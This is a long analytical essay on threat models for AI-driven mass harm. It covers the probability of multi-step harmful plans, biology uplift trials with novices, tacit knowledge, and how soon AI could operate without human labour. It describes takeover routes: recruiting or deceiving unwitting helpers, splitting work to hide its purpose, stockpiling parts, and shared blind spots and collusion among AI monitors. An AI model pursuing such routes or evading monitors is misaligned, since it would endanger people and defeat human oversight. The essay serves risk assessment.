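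The two sides also disagree about how persuasive AI could become, which affects how easily it could recruit helpers. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not become much better than trained people at persuading someone to act against their own interests. They note that participants in existing tests are only asked to change their minds or give a £20 bonus to charity, so they have little to lose. The forecasters see no reason why the most persuasive person so far should be the limit. But a plan may not need this kind of persuasion, because many helpers would be acting in their own interests, doing ordinary paid work without knowing its purpose.

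Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which describes a long causal chain between gains in capability and effects on society. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance if AI systems begin to improve themselves in a rapid loop. The forecasters expect such a loop. In October, The Ezra Klein Show interviewed Narayanan under the title *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026).

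### How the chances combine

Rapid self-improvement could make many steps of a harmful plan easier at once. Some arithmetic shows how large that effect can be, though the numbers here are illustrative and nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose a plan has six steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and the outcome of one step has no bearing on the others. The chance that all six succeed is

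0.5⁶ = 1/64, or about 1.6%

An actor with ten independent routes of this kind fails only if all ten fail. Its chance of at least one success is

1 − (63/64)¹⁰, or about 15%

So a long list of obstacles is less reassuring if there are many ways around them.

Often the steps are not independent. An AI that is good enough at planning and deception to get past one obstacle is more likely to get past the next. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the system is good enough to pass each step 95% of the time. Otherwise it passes each step about 31% of the time. The average for any one step is still

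0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.307 = 50%

but the chance that the whole plan succeeds is

0.3 × 0.95⁶ + 0.7 × 0.307⁶, or about 22%

That is 14 times as high as it would be if the steps were independent. Someone who estimated each step separately would get 50% for every step in both cases, so they could not tell the cases apart.

Extra routes add less when their success depends on a shared cause, such as how good the system is. If the ten routes are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one success rises from 22% with one route to about 31% with all ten. A good system will almost certainly succeed by at least one route, but a poor one will probably fail at all of them.

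Needing something scarce can lower the plan's chance of success again, provided that skill doesn't help the actor get it. If five of the steps share a cause as before, but the sixth requires a machine that the actor has only a 5% chance of accessing, however capable it is, the whole plan succeeds only about 1.2% of the time. If a more capable system could talk somebody into giving it access, the sixth step would share the same cause as the others, and most of this protection would disappear. In these terms, Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep access to power independent of capability, and the AI Futures Project doubts it.

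Actors can also try again. If the six steps are independent but the actor gets up to three tries at each, it passes each step 87.5% of the time and completes the plan about 45% of the time. If every failed attempt also has a 30% chance of exposing the plan and ending it, the chance of success falls to about 16%. Detection therefore protects people even when it misses most failures, because the actor has to escape notice after each failure.

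| Illustrative assumptions | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| Six independent steps at 50% | 1.6% |
| Ten independent routes of that kind | 15% |
| Six steps with a shared cause | 22% |
| Ten routes with a shared cause | 31% |
| Five steps with a shared cause, and a scarce means at 5% | 1.2% |
| Six independent steps, up to three tries at each | 45% |
| The same, with a 30% risk of exposure after each failure | 16% |

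Safeguards can also fail for a shared reason. Three independent monitors that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will all miss the same action only 0.1% of the time. But if they run on the same AI model, they may share a blind spot. If it covers 5% of dangerous actions, all three will miss the same action at least 5% of the time, which is 50 times as often. The AI Futures Project worries about an extreme version of this, in which the AI systems on both sides of a conflict are misaligned and make a deal with each other. Narayanan and Kapoor's layers of protection would work best if some did not rely on AI, such as a locked door or a second person's signature.

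### When does a missing means stop a plan?

A plan for mass harm fails if it needs something the actor cannot obtain, replace or work around before somebody intervenes. A plan to cause extinction by nuclear war alone would fail because there are too few warheads, and building thousands more would take years at sites that other governments watch. The shortage would not stop a plan that combined nuclear weapons with something else.

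If other people are already developing what is missing, the plan may only be delayed. The AI in the pandemic scenario lacks a way to operate after its human maintainers have died, and robotics companies are working on machines that could eventually provide one. Whether the delay saves anyone depends on how long the actor lasts. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that the missing means becomes available. An actor that can wait indefinitely will almost certainly get it. Now suppose that in every year when it does not arrive, there is a 30% chance that people discover the system or replace it with a newer one. The chance *P* that the means arrives in time satisfies

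*P* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × *P*

which gives about 27%. Routine replacement would stop the plan nearly three times out of four, even if nobody suspected anything. It would do much less good if the newer system had the same goal, as it might if its developers trained it in the same way.

An actor that lacks the means for one plan may also switch to another, and its final goal determines how dangerous the new plan is. A paperclip maximiser without the machinery to take over the planet might do best by running an ordinary factory well, which would harm nobody, at least until it had the means to do more. An actor that wants to harm people has no harmless alternative, so if it cannot kill everyone, it may try to kill thousands, perhaps by misusing systems other people have built.

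Some means are missing only because people keep them out of reach. In the climate scenario, the world's chemical industry could probably produce the gases. The actor lacks a way to do this unnoticed, but only as long as inspections continue.

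## How far do missing skills and materials hold people back, and does AI change that?

People with plenty of money who intended to do harm have failed because they lacked the necessary skills or materials. AI can now supply much of the knowledge beginners lack. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, held in the summer of 2025, beginners using AI finished a demanding set of tasks no more often than beginners using only the internet. Newer models give better advice, but advice can't replace a scarce material such as plutonium.

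### A bomb design without the material for a bomb

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to find out whether a country without nuclear weapons could design one from published sources. It hired physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience, gave them no secret documents, and asked for a bomb with a militarily useful yield. David Dobson and Robert Selden did most of the work. When they needed a test result, they described the test on paper, and the laboratory's experts replied with the likely outcome. The experiment ended in 1967, after about three person-years of work. The experts apparently judged the design credible, although much of their assessment is still secret.

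The physicists had no fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction, and no way to make any. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War, employed about 130,000 people at its peak and cost about $2 billion. More than 80% of that money went to building and running the plants that made fissile material, and about 4% went to the laboratory at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs.

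This comparison makes design look a little too easy. Dobson and Selden knew that such bombs work, which the wartime physicists did not, and they could draw on 20 more years of published physics. They also never had to manufacture parts and deal with defects such as cracks. But even a hundred times as much design work would have taken only 300 person-years.

The bottleneck for nuclear weapons is therefore a material, which governments can guard because the plants that make it are large, expensive and hard to hide. An AI system that explained bomb design perfectly would save a few person-years of work but leave most of the cost unchanged.

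Bostrom warns against taking comfort from this. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered "easy nukes", a way to release nuclear energy by, say, sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. We now know this is impossible, but nobody could have known before doing the physics. If it had been possible, one angry person could have destroyed a city with materials from a hardware shop, and no government could have guarded metal and glass as it guards plutonium.

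Nuclear weapons happen to be hard to build, but we cannot assume that the next dangerous invention will also need something scarce. The thought experiment is not evidence that an easily built weapon is possible, but it does mean that we have to examine each technology separately. It also points to the risk that an AI doing original research might find an easier method. Trials of beginners cannot measure that risk because they test how well people carry out known methods with an AI's help.

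Access to materials limits people less in biology than in nuclear physics. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) point out that biological threats start from things that occur in nature and require only ordinary laboratory equipment. Governments cannot lock up living organisms as they lock up plutonium, and one of the main barriers is the skill that complicated laboratory work demands.

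### A rich sect and a lone scientist

In the early 1990s, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, wanted to kill on a huge scale. The sect tried several times to spread bacteria or toxins in and around Tokyo, but as far as anyone knows, these attempts killed nobody. In one of them, members sprayed a strain of bacteria harmless enough for use in vaccines.

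In March 1995, members of Aum released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The attack fell far short of the sect's plans. Aum had built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but it never worked as intended.

Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed imprisoned members of Aum for a 2011 study and concluded that the group found chemical weapons easier than biological ones, partly because it lacked practical experience of biology. That experience was hard to gain because the group needed secrecy, so its leaders relied on members they trusted rather than on outsiders who knew the work.

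One sect's failure is weak evidence about what others could do. In 2001, letters containing anthrax sent to American journalists and politicians killed five people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory had sent them, acting alone, although a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence by itself could not establish this. If the FBI was right, one experienced person with access to a good laboratory did more damage with biology than a wealthy sect that lacked the experience.

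### Knowledge that is hard to write down

Most of what Aum lacked was tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up the idea in the 1960s as "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist can ride without being able to explain how, and nobody learns to ride from an explanation. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera describes laboratory skill as partly muscle memory and sense memory, which people acquire from mentors in the lab. Chip factories also depend on tacit knowledge.

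In a 1974 study, the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. The design was public and the scientists were experts, but none got a laser to work from written instructions alone. Those who succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one.

The concept of tacit knowledge is easy to stretch, however. Revill and Jefferson call it slippery, and argue that information technology has partly eroded the barrier it creates. For example, a video can show how firmly to shake a flask, which a paragraph cannot. Strictly speaking, tacit knowledge is only what people still cannot learn from text, pictures, video and a patient adviser available at any hour. A language model provides that kind of advice, so how much tacit knowledge remains is an empirical question.

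### Beginners at a computer

Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better people do a task with AI than with the other tools they would have, usually an internet search. It is easiest to measure for desk work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments eight sets of difficult problems to solve on a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some could use several leading models from mid-2025, and others had only the internet.

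Zhang and colleagues report that AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. Their headline figure, that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio, which compares successes with failures. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

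On most of the problem sets the best model did better alone than with a novice. On a set about molecular biology, AI alone scored 49%, experts 33% and novices with AI 25%. The novices evidently either didn't ask for good answers or didn't recognise them.

AI gave no advantage on one long design task, where people without it scored 58% and people with it 53%. All the participants had received the most relevant research paper, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the need for AI, because nobody had to find the paper. Some of the apparent uplift from AI may therefore be help with searching.

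AI brings a similar gain in written plans. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for a difficult laboratory procedure, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. The institute checked some plans in a real laboratory. But a plan that works for an expert may still fail when the non-expert who wrote it tries to carry it out.

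### Beginners in a laboratory

In a small hands-on pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory, to make common laboratory bacteria produce a protein related to insulin. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, while the other five could use only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished the three-day task, compared with one of the five without it.

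With so few people, this could easily be luck. If AI made no difference, a result at least as favourable to it would occur about 26% of the time. The experimenters also helped participants who got stuck, which narrows any gap between the groups. After a second attempt, the AI group had four successes. The paper reports three for the other group, but it describes one person succeeding at first and one more later, which makes two.

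The pilot is more useful for what the experimenters saw. In an early version, participants used a model that could talk and process video, and it kept telling them to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. The later model did not do this, but its answers were often so long that reading them slowed people down.

The research nonprofit Active Site then ran a much larger randomised trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From late June to late August 2025, 153 beginners worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for four hours a day, five days a week. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, while 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' filters against dangerous biology questions turned off. Participants knew what they had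 to achieve but not how, and the scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

There were five tasks. Three of them, the core tasks, stand for the main skills involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus in the trial was harmless and could not multiply on its own. Active Site gives these success rates for the single tasks:

| Task | With AI | Internet alone |
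|---|---|---|
| Measuring out tiny amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row was the main measure, and it rests on nine people, four with AI and five without. A difference of one person is almost no evidence about whether AI helps. The 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from about a quarter of the completion rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

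Individual steps give more information than whole tasks because more people completed them. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last step of the DNA task. The AI group also succeeded with the human cells about six days sooner on average. When they pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, Hong and colleagues' best estimate was that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. Together, the results suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely.

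People who succeeded at one task were also more likely to succeed at another, partly because only those who had succeeded with the human cells could try to produce the virus. If success at the virus and DNA tasks had been otherwise unrelated, about 3% of the AI group and 2% of the other group would have completed all three core tasks. The actual rates were about twice as high in the AI group and three times as high in the other group. Multiplying the average rates gives too low an answer, as it does for the harmful plans whose steps share a cause, because some people are good at most of the steps.

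### What forecasters expected

The result surprised people who study these risks for a living. Before it came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, what share of each group would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give the median answers:

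| | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit, but its results count against most of these predictions. Even at the top of the confidence interval, AI would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 17%, well below the overall forecast of 27%. The virologists' predictions were the furthest off, perhaps because they have forgotten how hard the work was when they started. There were only 17 virologists, however, so the ranking of the groups is uncertain.

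The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the result of the trial. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

They expected a bigger effect if a later trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate would then rise to 0.7%, so a fivefold gain in beginners' skill would roughly double the risk. That makes sense if much of the risk comes from accidents and trained people, or if skilled beginners would still lack something else.

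### Was tacit knowledge the obstacle?

The simplest explanation for the gap between results at a desk and in the laboratory is that a model can provide instructions but not the practical skill to carry them out. Some of what participants reported fits this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, and a video can show a technique that text only describes. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

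Other findings fit less well. More than half of the internet group kept cells alive without a teacher, although this task was supposed to depend most on tacit knowledge because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize when cells look healthy. AI also seemed to help most with this task. Its worst result was on the DNA task, which begins with a decision that a person can make entirely at a desk.

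In November 2026 researchers from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and from RAND published an analysis of what had gone wrong there. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having asked for the right materials, and only 12 of them completed the task, so the difficulty appeared to lie in the work at the bench. But many of the 56 had asked for several materials, some right and some wrong, and later used the wrong ones. The new count is:

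| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 77 |
| Asked for materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) carried it out, compared with 21% on the old count. Lack of hands-on skill was one obstacle. Another was that the models' advice was often wrong and beginners could not tell.

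If better advice had given all 60 people who asked for materials a correct plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That is 32% of the group, compared with 18% of the people who had only the internet. This estimate is optimistic because the people who found the right plan were probably more careful than the rest and might have done better at the bench anyway. Even so, about two thirds of the group would have failed. Seventeen people never asked for materials, and about 35 would have failed at the work itself.

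Beginners' difficulty using AI may also explain part of the gap. A virologist knows the technical terms and notices when a model's answer is absurd, and experts wrote the questions in the tests on which models beat experts. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never showed the model a photograph of their work, although a photograph might have revealed the problem. Hong and colleagues also found no sign that people who used AI more did better with the human cells.

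By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute reports from its own unpublished studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who consult it more are more likely to succeed. Without success rates for people who had no AI, these results do not show that AI helped. Those who consulted it more may also have succeeded because they tried harder.

### Newer models and better-trained people

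The models in the trial are now more than a year old. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and they handle badly worded questions much better. Both changes would especially help beginners, so the researchers expect a new trial could find greater uplift. No published laboratory trial seems to have used 2026 models yet. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters predicted that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. They made those predictions before anyone had shown how much of the failure came from bad advice. Parry and colleagues also note that AI's scores on written tests have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

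New models still have trouble with some laboratory decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) contains 20 tasks built from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. Each task stops where the scientists had to choose their next experiment, and the model has to choose instead. The best two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom picked the right next one. But a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria follow what the laboratory decided, so a model may have lost marks for a sensible alternative.

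Working scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

The trials are slow compared with the pace of AI development. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, a researcher who helped run the Active Site trial says that developers launched four new frontier models while it was under way. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year. The researcher would like a similar trial about every six months, to check whether the quicker written tests can still be trusted. The researcher adds that a trial may understate what AI can do in the real world, where people have longer to learn to use it and others build tools around it.

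The same post argues that trials should include experts. An experienced biologist already has the hands-on skill that beginners lacked, and can spot the kind of mistake that led them to the wrong materials. Such a biologist may lack only a few pieces of specialised knowledge, which a model could provide. Anthropic has reported that biologists with doctorates wrote better plans with its models than with the internet alone, although none of the plans was fully workable. But there are far fewer experts than beginners, and experts usually have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice what they were doing.

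Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience was never much of a barrier, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. They conclude that society should not rely on people lacking those skills. The trial partly supports this, since 55% of beginners learned to keep human cells alive in eight weeks without a teacher or an AI. But only 6.6% of them completed all three core tasks, and Aum's biological weapons program failed despite having years. So few people may be able to complete a whole project, even if basic skills are common.

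### Working through other people's hands

Researchers designed these trials with human wrongdoers in mind, but an AI system with a harmful goal and no robots would face a similar problem, because it would have to work through people. The AI group's results suggest that if such a system had recruited beginners in 2025 and advised them by text, roughly one in twenty would have completed the core tasks. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were in charge and the models only answered questions. Many participants never thought to send photographs, but a system that supervised its recruits might insist on one at every step.

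A group can have a much higher chance of success than any one of its members. If each of 20 recruits had an independent 5.2% chance, at least one would succeed about 66% of the time. But if each also had a 2% chance of reporting the project, as in the earlier example of a secret plan, it would stay secret only about 67% of the time. The chance that at least one recruit succeeds and nobody reports the project would be about 44%, or less if the recruits all relied on the same bad advice and failed together.

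A system with money would do better to hire people who already have the skill. Trained staff might recognise what they were making, so the system would have to deceive them or divide the work so that nobody saw the whole. Dividing the work would make mistakes harder to catch, because people who don't know the purpose of their work are less likely to notice them.

The trial also left out much of what a real project needs. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a real actor would have to obtain without arousing suspicion. Participants also practised each skill separately and never had to combine them in one project. The pathogen scenario that RAND could not rule out requires still more. Better advice would help with some of this, such as choosing what to buy, but it would not persuade a supplier to sell to a customer who fails its checks.

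## How long would AI systems depend on human labour?

AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. Forecasts of when this will end range from less than ten years to fifty or more, mainly because forecasters disagree about when robots will be skilled and durable enough to do the work. By several estimates, the number of such robots could then double about once a year.

### If everybody died today

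In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dying within the same second. AI Impacts points out that the AI would then lose too, because its computers run on electricity from a grid that people operate and repair. Its graphics chips last about five to seven years, and only a few companies can carry out each step in making new ones. Much of their engineers' knowledge is tacit, and other companies have found it hard to copy.

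The grid would probably fail long before the world ran out of chips. An AI that needed only 1% of the existing chips at a time could keep the rest as spares. If each set lasted five years, the whole stock would last 500 years, minus any chips damaged in storage. Solar panels might power a small data centre for a long time. But something would have to replace failed parts and bring the spare chips from storage, and an AI without robots could not do that.

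AI Impacts considers several ways an AI might get around its dependence on human workers. It might work out how to run the whole supply chain itself, but its future would then depend on skills it had never tried. If it practised first, people would probably notice, because it is much easier to see that an AI is making semiconductors than to tell whether it is lying about its goals. It might persuade or force the necessary workers to help, but there are a great many of them, in many countries. One reader objected that AI Impacts had not approached these problems as an AI trying to solve them would, and had therefore missed partial solutions. For instance, an AI could order years' worth of spare parts in advance, which might look like ordinary business.

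Under this argument, an AI has a reason to keep people alive only if it knows that it needs them and cares about the years ahead. A power cut several years away would hardly deter the short-sighted agent that used its delusion box without protecting it. Even a patient AI would need only enough people to do the work, and it could rule them. AI Impacts also accepts that an AI might destroy itself along with everyone else, just as some murderers also kill themselves. The reason to spare people disappears once machines can do their jobs, so RAND's team included the ability to operate without people among the requirements for extinction.

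### What self-sufficient AI would have to do

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposed "self-sufficient AI" as a milestone for this point. The term means a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power stations, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra prefers this milestone to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work people do, because people keep arguing about whether a given system qualifies.

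Just to stay switched on, the AI systems would have to operate robots that maintain the power supply and the buildings. At first they could make more copies by running more efficient software on the same chips. Eventually they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. To last for centuries, they would also need substitutes for materials that ran out, and protection from geomagnetic storms and their own pollution.

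An AI that could do all this in principle would not be self-sufficient if people still ran the power stations. Cotra expects the AI industry to close that gap within a couple of years, because AI companies already automate as much of their own work as they can. She thinks self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and is more likely than not to exist within ten. But she thinks the danger could start before then, because AI systems might take and keep control of the world while still relying on people for important physical work.

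### Ten years or fifty

Later in 2026, Cotra debated this forecast in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Lee has reported on robots for years, and they have often spread more slowly than he expected. Six years before the debate, he watched Starship's small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus. They worked well, and he thought they would soon be everywhere, but they still aren't, even though the company has grown a lot. Self-driving cars could handle 99% of situations about ten years ago, and nobody could predict how long the remaining 1% would take. Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the physical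 abilities of a person to 100 million or more affordable robots that are easy to repair.

Cotra suspects that today's humanoid robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies. If so, better AI could make existing robots useful suddenly. Lee emphasises the bodies more. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. The debate's moderator, Clara Collier, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that we don't even have sensors that could record what touch contributes to human dexterity. Others reply that different sensors might work instead, as radar and lasers make up for the weaknesses of a self-driving car's cameras.

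Good evidence shows that a clumsy hand can do a lot under skilled control. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. But he also notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, so the machines must have been slower or more expensive than hands. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people had fitted bigger knobs to existing machines.

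If robots are limited by their software, more computing power may not be enough to improve it. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds AI safety research, reports that the largest models for handling objects are trained with about 1% of the computing power used for leading models in other fields. These models seem to be short of data rather than computing power, because nobody has recorded physical work on the scale that people have written text. This shortage could ease quickly if companies put many robots to work and recorded what they did.

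*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a more pessimistic estimate, using an economic model in which physical tasks take far more computing than mental ones. In its numerical example, machines take over the mental task after about 12 years and the physical one after about 92. The 92-year figure assumes that the whole world's AI computing in 2025 came to 10²² operations a year, but a single H100 chip does about 3 × 10²². The AI chips running at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s, so together they could do about 5 × 10²⁹ operations a year, half of what the example requires for the physical task. It is reasonable to expect machines to take over physical work later than mental work, but the 92-year figure can't be used to estimate how much later.

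### What robots can do in late 2026

Humanoid robots now do some factory jobs well when the work hardly varies. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes robots that separate pieces of fabric for sewing, with a 97% success rate for one type of fabric and garment. Another robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, and on a seat-belt parts line it cut a step from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. These are the makers' own results at single work stations. The manager of the company behind the fabric robots says the robots cannot run a whole production process without people.

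Average performance is lower. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, cites an estimate that humanoids in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans". Industry executives quoted in *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026) say the machines struggle with tasks that require intuition or a departure from routine. This is a particular problem for self-sufficiency, because repairs vary much more than assembly.

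Production of humanoid robots is growing fast from a small base. Denain and Rivière estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and had been doubling production every six months. According to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), the research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter. The totals are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide counts of 19,100 and 22,000, but also a count of over 30,000 for Chinese makers alone.

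Few of these robots replace workers. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing took 13% of them and logistics 5%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). By its count, the manufacturing share was about 2,900 humanoids for all the world's factories. By comparison, China alone made 556,000 industrial robots in 2025, most of them fixed machines built for a single job. Most of the third-quarter growth in humanoids came from robots that serve the public in places such as parks and shops.

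Lee expects companies to prefer specialised machines, with a person nearby to carry parts and fix breakdowns. This could automate 99% of a job and still leave the person indispensable. He would take rapid growth in the number of humanoid robots as a sign that he is wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. The 2026 figures provide some evidence against him on how many humanoids there are, but so far little on how useful they are.

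### Ten doublings

Suppose there are 10,000 robots that can do everything a person can, and a self-sufficient AI population needs 10 million. Each doubling multiplies the number by two, and

10,000 × 2¹⁰ = 10.24 million

so it takes ten doublings. If all the humanoids made in 2025 and shipped in the first nine months of 2026 still work, the world already has about 54,000, though none of them can do everything a person can. From there it takes about seven and a half.

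| Time for each doubling | From 10,000 to 10 million | From 54,000 to 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 years | 7.5 years |
| Six months | 5 years | 3.8 years |
| Three months | 2.5 years | 1.9 years |

Robots would also get cheaper as production grew. Todd (2025), in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, assumes that the cost falls by 20% each time production doubles, as it has for solar panels. At that rate, a robot that now costs $100,000 would cost about $11,000 after ten doublings.

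Growth at this pace needs factories and parts. Denain and Rivière find that a new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are the precision gears in the joints, and the world makes enough of them for about 500,000 humanoids a year. If robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think production could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At the higher rates, the world would have 10 million humanoids by about the end of 2031. These estimates assume that people build and staff the factories. IDC (2026), a market research firm, expects just over 510,000 shipments in 2030 without a sudden jump in usefulness.

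Cotra asked Lee whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee replied that manufacturing costs fall predictably, but durability is a separate problem. A human body can work for decades and heals after a cut, but a robot whose elbow motor fails every week is not worth buying, however cheap it is to make.

The effect of durability is easy to calculate. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, distinguish robots made by people from robots made by other robots. In the second case, the population can sustain its own growth only if each working robot produces new ones faster than robots wear out. In the simplest version,

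growth rate = *b* − 1/*L*

where *b* is the number of new robots that each robot helps to build in a year, and *L* is how many years a robot lasts. Zaccone and colleagues add a factor for robots becoming more or less productive as their numbers grow. Without it, suppose each robot adds one robot a year. If robots last ten years, the population doubles in about nine months. If they last 18 months, it takes about two years. If they last one year, the population never grows.

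Human factories can cope with poor durability because people do the repairs and make the replacements. A self-sufficient population would have to use its own robots for both, and the time they spent on repairs would lower *b*.

### Chip factories and tacit knowledge

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of specialists in Taiwan know things nobody has written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault. An AI that had read every textbook would be in much the same position.

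Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on chip production before anyone vanishes, because the work is so valuable. Cotra adds that by then the systems may learn well enough to improve by trial and error, even if they do the job badly at first. Lee accepts that companies will try to automate the work, but doubts that a factory would gain much from replacing its staff, since machines probably do most of the routine work already.

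Harry Collins's study of laser builders supports Lee up to a point, since none of the builders succeeded from written instructions alone. But they could ask only other people for help. An AI system that had watched a factory through its sensors for years would have records that no apprentice ever had, and every copy of the system could use them. How much it knew would depend on how much of the factory's work it had already done, so we learn little about a factory that AI has run for five years by imagining that today's workers vanish.

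Better knowledge might not speed up production much. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that even if an AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, leading chip factories might still expand at about the same pace over the next decade. Their growth depends heavily on buildings and specialised equipment, which office work cannot replace.

### People with earpieces

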